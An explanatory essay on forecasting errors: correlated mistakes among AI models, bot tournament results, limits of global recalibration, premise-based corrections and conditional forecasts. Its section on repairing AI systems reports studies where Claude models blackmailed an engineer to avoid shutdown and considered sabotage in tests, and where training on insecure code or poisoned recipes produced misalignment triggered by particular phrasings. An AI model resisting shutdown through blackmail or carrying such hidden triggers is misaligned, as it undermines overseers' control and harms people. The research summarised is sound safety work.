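The trend in the true values has an even stronger effect on yes-or-no forecasts. Spiro's study used questions from Metaculus and three models that are now old: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their signed errors correlated at 0.77. Some answers may have been in the models' training data, so he removed the 27% of questions on which all three were correct and nearly certain, and the correlation was then 0.78.

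This filter addresses leaked answers but not the shared outcome, which is part of both errors in every pair. Suppose half the events happen. Two forecasters give an average of 65% to events that happen and 40% to events that don't, and within each group their forecasts vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their average errors are −0.35 and +0.40, so the outcome alone produces a covariance of (0.75/2)² = 0.141. The correlation between their errors is

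0.141 / (0.141 + 0.04) = 0.78.

These forecasters share no mistaken beliefs. Their Brier score of 0.18 is also close to the models' scores of 0.16 to 0.18. A correlation of 0.77 therefore can't show that the three models were effectively one forecaster.

Spiro's comparison with the lower correlations among human forecasters has the same weakness. More accurate forecasters respond more strongly to evidence of what will happen, so the outcome contributes less to their errors. The Metaculus community had an error of 0.084 on these questions, about half that of the best model, and this accuracy could partly explain the lower correlation among people.

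He also looked for signs that people had begun to copy the models. Community forecasts on 179 questions moved towards the models' answers after the release of ChatGPT, but they also moved towards the truth. Once he accounted for this, he found no clear effect of the models. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out copying.

### Teams of forecasting bots

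Metaculus also runs tournaments in which AI forecasting bots compete with ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 points per question against the professionals, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A score of zero is a draw.

Metaculus found a similar pattern in its spring 2026 tournament. The best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, until the results levelled off at about 50 members. Organisers had chosen the members by their results on other questions, so the small teams' better scores didn't come from picking bots already known to have done well on these questions.

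If the weaker bots' errors had been independent and balanced, adding hundreds of them should not have hurt the team so much, so they must have leaned in the same direction on many questions. They could have done this without sharing a false belief, for example by missing the same news story. Metaculus combines forecasts on yes-or-no questions by taking the median, so if ten good bots find the story and forecast 90%, while 200 others miss it and forecast 60%, the team's forecast will be 60%. Weak members can therefore explain the result as well as a shared misconception can, and Metaculus suggests that the gains disappeared because the additional bots were less skilled.

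Some of the bots shared an obvious influence. Metaculus ran more than a third of the 173 spring entrants itself and gave them essentially the same instructions, including a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. That is usually sound advice, but when things change quickly it can make many bots too slow to react at the same time. An analyst could separate this effect from poor forecasting ability by comparing teams of equally accurate bots, where some teams share instructions and others have different instructions for each bot.

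### Why models share errors

When models make the same mistakes, an auditor should first consider wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions, which are often the easiest explanations to check. On the Colombian test, Manrique and colleagues examined the ten hardest questions. Two depended on a document the models had not received, one on a court ruling too recent for their training, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Others were ambiguous or involved disputed legal doctrine. These faults explain some of the most widespread failures, but ten questions are only 3% of the test.

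Faulty tests can't explain all of the shared mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key and ruled out errors in it as the main cause. In the study of false agreement, the models' errors still had a correlation of 0.28 on simple factual statements with almost no labelling mistakes. Kohli's judges had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation there. Kim and colleagues' agreement rates don't rule out labelling mistakes or ambiguity.

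Models may also have inherited human errors from the texts they learned from. Kohli's main result rules out the simplest version of this idea, because his answer key was the majority human answer. A judge that repeated a mistake most annotators made would have been marked correct, although judges could still have picked up a minority's mistakes. The judges often reported a contradiction where people did not, and this accounted for 51% of their wrong answers when all nine were wrong. The models may have been using a different definition of "contradiction" from the annotators', in which case they shared a disagreement with people rather than an inherited error.

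Spiro argues that the models inherited their errors. He calculated the average error of the models and of the Metaculus community in five subject areas. Across these areas, the two sets of errors correlated at 0.87 for questions that resolved before ChatGPT appeared and at −0.28 for later questions. But five areas are very few, and the 0.87 was not quite significant at the 5% level. The models and the community were also answering the same questions. If unexpectedly many technology forecasts came true, both would appear too pessimistic about technology, even if neither had learned from the other.

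The remaining possible explanations are overlapping training data and similar training methods. Most large models learn from much of the same public internet, use similar network designs and are then trained further on human ratings. Differences between companies seem to matter little. Kohli's judges had an average error correlation of about 0.44 when they came from the same company and 0.39 when they came from different ones. This makes it unlikely that one company's private data or methods caused most of the overlap, but it doesn't show which of the things the companies have in common did.

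None of these studies can separate the effects of training data and training method, because they compared finished models that differed in both. To do so, researchers would have to train some models on different texts with the same method, and others on the same texts with different methods, then compare their errors. That would be expensive for large models, but small ones might be enough for a first test.

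## What to change after a run of related misses

A forecaster who discovers a run of related misses has two main options. They can recalibrate, which means shifting every probability by the amount past results suggest, or they can find the premise that failed and revise only the forecasts that depend on it.

Recalibrating doesn't require knowing why the forecasts missed. Dawid describes the common form: if it rained on only 20% of the days that a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain, people who hear "30%" should assume 20%. But this treats all forecasts with the same number alike, whatever their subject.

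In the six-theme record, a calibration curve would change nothing, because exactly 70% of the events forecast at 70% happened. The forecaster would keep giving 70% to migration questions, where one event in ten happened, and to election questions, where all ten did. In other records, recalibration can also change forecasts it shouldn't. If eight of ten export deals forecast at 80% fail, and there are no other results at 80%, the curve shows a hit rate of 20%. A forecaster who applied that rate to every 80% forecast would cut a museum's chance of opening on schedule to 20% because eight export deals failed.

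### Why a coherent forecaster can't recalibrate everything

Kadane and Lichtenstein reported an early version of a theorem about such rules in 1982. It shows that a rule that merely transforms stated probabilities can't keep them coherent unless it leaves them all unchanged. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, give a short proof. Let f be the rule, so that a stated probability p becomes f(p). The theorem has four assumptions:

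- The new probability depends only on the old one, and not on what the event is.
- The old probabilities obey the laws of probability.
- The new probabilities obey them too.
- For any whole number n, the forecaster can name n equally likely events of which exactly one will happen.

The last assumption is easy to meet. Anyone who thinks tomorrow's temperature could take any value in a continuous range can cut that range into n equally likely parts. The proof then takes four steps:

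1. Each of the n events has an old probability of 1/n, so its new probability is f(1/n).
2. Exactly one of them will happen, so the new probabilities must add up to 1. Therefore n × f(1/n) = 1, and f(1/n) = 1/n.
3. Now take any k of the events. The old probability that one of these k will happen is k/n, so the new one is f(k/n).
4. The new probability must also equal the sum of the k separate new probabilities. Therefore f(k/n) = k × f(1/n) = k/n.

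So the rule leaves every fraction unchanged. Any other probability has fractions as close to it as we like on either side. Since an event can't be more probable than a broader event that includes it, the rule can't change these probabilities either.

Suppose a forecaster tries to correct overconfidence by moving every probability a third of the way towards 50%. This turns 80% into 70% and 20% into 30%, which works for a yes-or-no question because the two still add up to 100%. But three candidates with chances of 80%, 10% and 10% would get 70%, 23% and 23%, which add up to about 117%. The forecaster could scale these down to add up to 100%, which gives the leader 60%. But then 80% becomes 70% in a race between two candidates and 60% in a race between three, so the adjusted probability depends on the number of candidates as well as the original probability.

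### When rough recalibration is still useful

The theorem is about coherence and doesn't show that recalibrated forecasts are less accurate. Recalibration can still help if one of the assumptions fails, or if the user needs only separate answers to yes-or-no questions and can tolerate some incoherence.

The first assumption fails when the correction depends on the kind of event. Kadane and Fischhoff give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts rain too often. Lowering an 80% chance of rain to 70%, which raises the chance of no rain from 20% to 30%, may well improve the forecasts. The theorem only rules out lowering every 80% forecast to 70%, including an 80% chance of no rain.

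The second assumption fails when the original numbers are incoherent, as AI models' forecasts often are. Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence when the events had richer logical relationships, and irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold. The theorem doesn't rule out improving such forecasts, but it doesn't guarantee improvement either. Yuan and colleagues used Platt scaling, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve to past results, to adjust forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The Brier score got 1.7% worse, and violations of the rule that the probabilities of alternatives must add up to 100% grew by 28%.

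A curve can also fail when the questions change. People tend to be overconfident on tests where they get about 60% of the answers right and underconfident where they get about 80% right. Kadane and Fischhoff warn that a curve from a hard test could therefore lower forecasts on an easy test when it should raise them. They would rather improve the original forecasts, with prompt feedback and consistency checks. Kadane and Lichtenstein had earlier suspected that training people to be calibrated was a misplaced effort.

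With crowds, recalibration has a better record. The average of many people's forecasts is usually too close to 50%, so analysts often improve it by moving it closer to 0% or 100%. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, point out that this can backfire when everyone starts from the same biased belief. Suppose all the forecasters begin at 70%, and their private information brings the average down to 60%. That information is evidence against the event, but a typical adjustment away from 50% raises the forecast to 69%. An equally strong adjustment away from the shared starting point of 70% lowers it to 49%.

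Peker and Wilkening estimate the forecasters' shared starting belief by asking each person for a forecast and a guess at the average of everyone else's. In their model, the two numbers match only when a person's private information hasn't moved them from that belief. In preliminary tests on 910 tasks, including science statements and art prices, their method was better calibrated than simpler ones. It is still a kind of recalibration, but it corrects for the shared belief, which the average forecast alone doesn't reveal.

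### How far a correction should spread

After eight failures in ten, the earlier comparison of three hypotheses gave a probability of 0.80 that the forecasts rested on a false premise. Suppose a similar question is still open, and any shock will have passed before it resolves. If the premise is false, the event has a 40% chance. Under the other two hypotheses the original 80% is right. The revised forecast is

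0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 40% = 48%.

Other open questions depend on the premise to different degrees, so the forecaster has to ask what each probability would be if the premise were false:

| Open question | If the premise is sound | If the premise is false | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another export deal succeeds | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| The port handles more cargo than last year | 80% | 70% | 72% |
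| The museum opens on schedule | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| An exporter asks for state aid | 20% | 60% | 52% |

Three questions in this table have the same original forecast but different revised forecasts. A calibration curve could not produce this, because it adjusts equal forecasts equally. The last forecast rises even though the misses were on events that did not happen.

The revised forecast also depends on timing. If the next export deal comes due while a possible shock is still going on, the shock hypothesis implies only about a 10% chance of success rather than 80%, so the revised forecast is 34% instead of 48%. A forecaster may therefore have good reason to cut forecasts for this year more sharply than forecasts for next year.

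### A procedure for the next round

A forecaster can prepare for related misses in five steps:

1. Write down the premises behind each forecast when making it. Without such notes, nobody can tell later who had allowed for a war. Notes also help when two forecasts conflict. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a candidate who has a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. One forecast must be wrong, but the numbers don't show which, and changing both to 45% may spoil the one that was right. Their method therefore compares the reasoning as well.
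2. Group the questions by premise before any of them resolve. This prevents the forecaster from building a group out of the misses. A question can belong to several groups, since an oil price forecast may rest on both a ceasefire and a mild winter.
3. Make joint or conditional forecasts within each group. Ten new export deals at 48% each would have only a 4% chance of eight or more successes if they were independent. But they all depend on whether the same premise is false. If the deals are otherwise independent, the chance is 68% with a sound premise and 1% with a false one, so the overall chance is about one in seven.
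4. Look for questions on which the rival explanations disagree. An export deal has an 80% chance if the premise is sound and 40% if it is false, so a success favours the sound premise by 2 to 1 and a failure favours the false one by 3 to 1. A question with the same probability either way can't help. The quickest test may be a question about the premise itself, such as whether foreign buyers can still get credit.
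5. Test the correction on new questions. Any correction will fit the misses that suggested it, so the forecaster should record the original, recalibrated and corrected forecasts for each new question and compare their Brier scores later. Questions from a different period are best, because a single trend can flatter a correction, as it may have flattered Todd's improved AI forecasts.

The first three steps take the most time, and a forecaster with hundreds of questions may want to record only the premises that support many of them.

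### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives an event's probability on the assumption that something else happens. Two of them, together with the probability of the premise, make up an ordinary forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks a war has a 90% chance of ending by spring. Oil has an 85% chance of staying cheap if it does and a 35% chance if it doesn't. The overall forecast for cheap oil is

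0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%.

If the war drags on, the forecaster already has the revised forecast of 35%. They wrote it down before the misses could influence it, which makes it harder to deny the misses or overreact to them.

People seldom forecast every combination of premises because the number grows quickly, reaching 1,024 with ten yes-or-no premises. AI models could forecast them all cheaply, and on ordinary questions they are now about as good as the best people. Wilson reports that the professionals' lead over the ten best bots in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935).

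In November 2026, it was still unclear whether AI models could also make good conditional forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a blog post based on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute had tested this about a year earlier. The models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The researchers thought newer models were still worse than top superforecasters but wouldn't guess how they compared with an average smart person. They expected gradual improvement and planned to have a better measure within months.

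Companies and researchers already use conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a service that forecasts both branches of a condition together, because two separate runs might give inconsistent forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* queries several models each week about catastrophic risks, including how those risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

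Conditional forecasts are hard to check partly because history runs only once. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem with computer simulations. They paused eight games of Freeciv, a strategy game about rival civilisations, and replayed each one 1,000 times from the same point to find the true probabilities. Twenty-four AI models forecast events in these games, then learned one true fact about what happened next and forecast again.

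The models usually revised their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Where the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, they got the direction right 86% to 94% of the time. Yet on average their second forecasts were no more accurate than their first. No model did better than a simple rule that ignored the fact and used the event's frequency in other games. This suggests that when a premise fails, a model can help identify which forecasts should fall but is much less reliable on how far to lower them.

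The models may be better than these results indicate. Lee and colleagues ran them at the lowest reasoning setting where they could. The models also saw only a written summary of each game, while the true probabilities reflected its full state. The models did better at forecasting how many people would catch a disease after a vaccination campaign in a simulated epidemic. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, but the instructions stated how effective the vaccine was, so the models had less to work out.

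Alexander also distinguishes conditional forecasts from causal ones. If the Democrats win an election, the economy may be more likely to do badly the following year, but only because a bad economy helped them win. Someone deciding how to vote needs the causal forecast, but a forecaster who has learned that a premise was false usually needs the conditional one, because the failed premise is also evidence about whatever caused it to fail.

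### Repairing an AI system

Developers face the same choice when an AI model fails an evaluation. They can train the model on examples like the ones it failed, or look for the cause and try to remove it. Training on similar examples almost always improves the score, but if the cause remains, the evaluation can no longer detect it.

Anthropic tested this after its Claude 4 models behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In some cases a model blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They measured how often each version did something unethical in three kinds of test, which offered opportunities for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

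| Added training | Amount of text (tokens) | Bad behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

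The last two methods did equally well on these tests. But training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader assessment that the researchers had held out, and the model trained on giving advice did best there. The advice examples were less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk about it, so improvement on the tests after advice training was better evidence of a general change.

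Anthropic had already used the narrower method in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on similar dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. The two models differed in other ways, so the experiments with Sonnet 4 are stronger evidence.

The researchers also compared three possible causes: safety training that accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, bad habits picked up from other training, and gaps in the safety training, which they favour. Most of the safety training was conversations, so when a model had to act on its own, it may have fallen back on what it had learned from its first training texts, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Models behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Adding documents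 about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Further training with rewards did not undo the improvement, which counts against the first two explanations.

This is good evidence that the repair works but weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right, because stories about well-behaved AIs might help whatever the original cause was. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. They also think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as a model's vulnerability to one trick for getting around its safeguards. In that case there may be no wider cause for the training to hide.

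An unseen evaluation can still miss a cause if it tests the wrong conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) revisited the models that became broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Mixing harmless conversations into the training data seemed to prevent this. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when the researchers asked for the answers as computer code, that model's rate was 25%, and a model trained on only 20% insecure code had a rate of 22%.

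The same pattern appeared with recipes. In one model's training data, 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes containing poison, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

In one of the original controls, training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching seemed harmless. But when Dubiński and colleagues presented the questions as class material, a newer model trained this way, GPT-4.1, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, though GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. Training on good examples after the bad ones worked better. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, even when the prompt resembled the bad data.

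A developer should judge a repair on two kinds of new test. Some should be far from the training data, to see whether the improvement is general. Others should deliberately resemble the data suspected of causing the fault, just as one might ask a forecaster new questions that depend on the premise they say they have corrected.

### False explanations and overcorrection

After a run of misses, a forecaster may blame the wrong premise. Suppose ten premises would each explain the eight failed export deals equally well, and the prior probability of 0.1 is divided equally among them. The chance that one of the ten is false is still 80%, but each has only an 8% chance of being the false one. The forecast for a new question that rests on just one of them should fall from 80% to about 77%, not to 48%.

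A forecaster who picks one of the ten because it makes a good story, and treats it as certainly false, will cut the forecast on that question to 40%. The expected Brier score will then be 0.147 worse than if the forecaster had known the right probability. Leaving the forecast at 80% would make the score only 0.013 worse, so the overconfident correction is about eleven times as bad as doing nothing. Overshooting is much less serious if there is only one plausible candidate for the error. The expected score is then 0.031 worse at 40%, compared with 0.025 for the correct adjustment to 48% and 0.129 for no change.

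Forecasters can overcorrect after a painful miss. Some pollsters' efforts to stop undercounting Trump voters, for example, may have contributed to their error in 2026. Forecasters can guard against this by weighting each explanation for a miss by its probability, as long as they include the possibility that their premise was sound and they were unlucky.

Someone who forecasts many different things can reasonably skip most of the record-keeping and run an occasional test for overdispersion. If a false premise supports forecasts on only three of 100 questions, cutting those three from 80% to 48% lowers the average forecast by less than one percentage point. But questions on different subjects can share a broad premise, such as that next year will be much like this one. The average also matters little to someone who has staked money on those three questions together.
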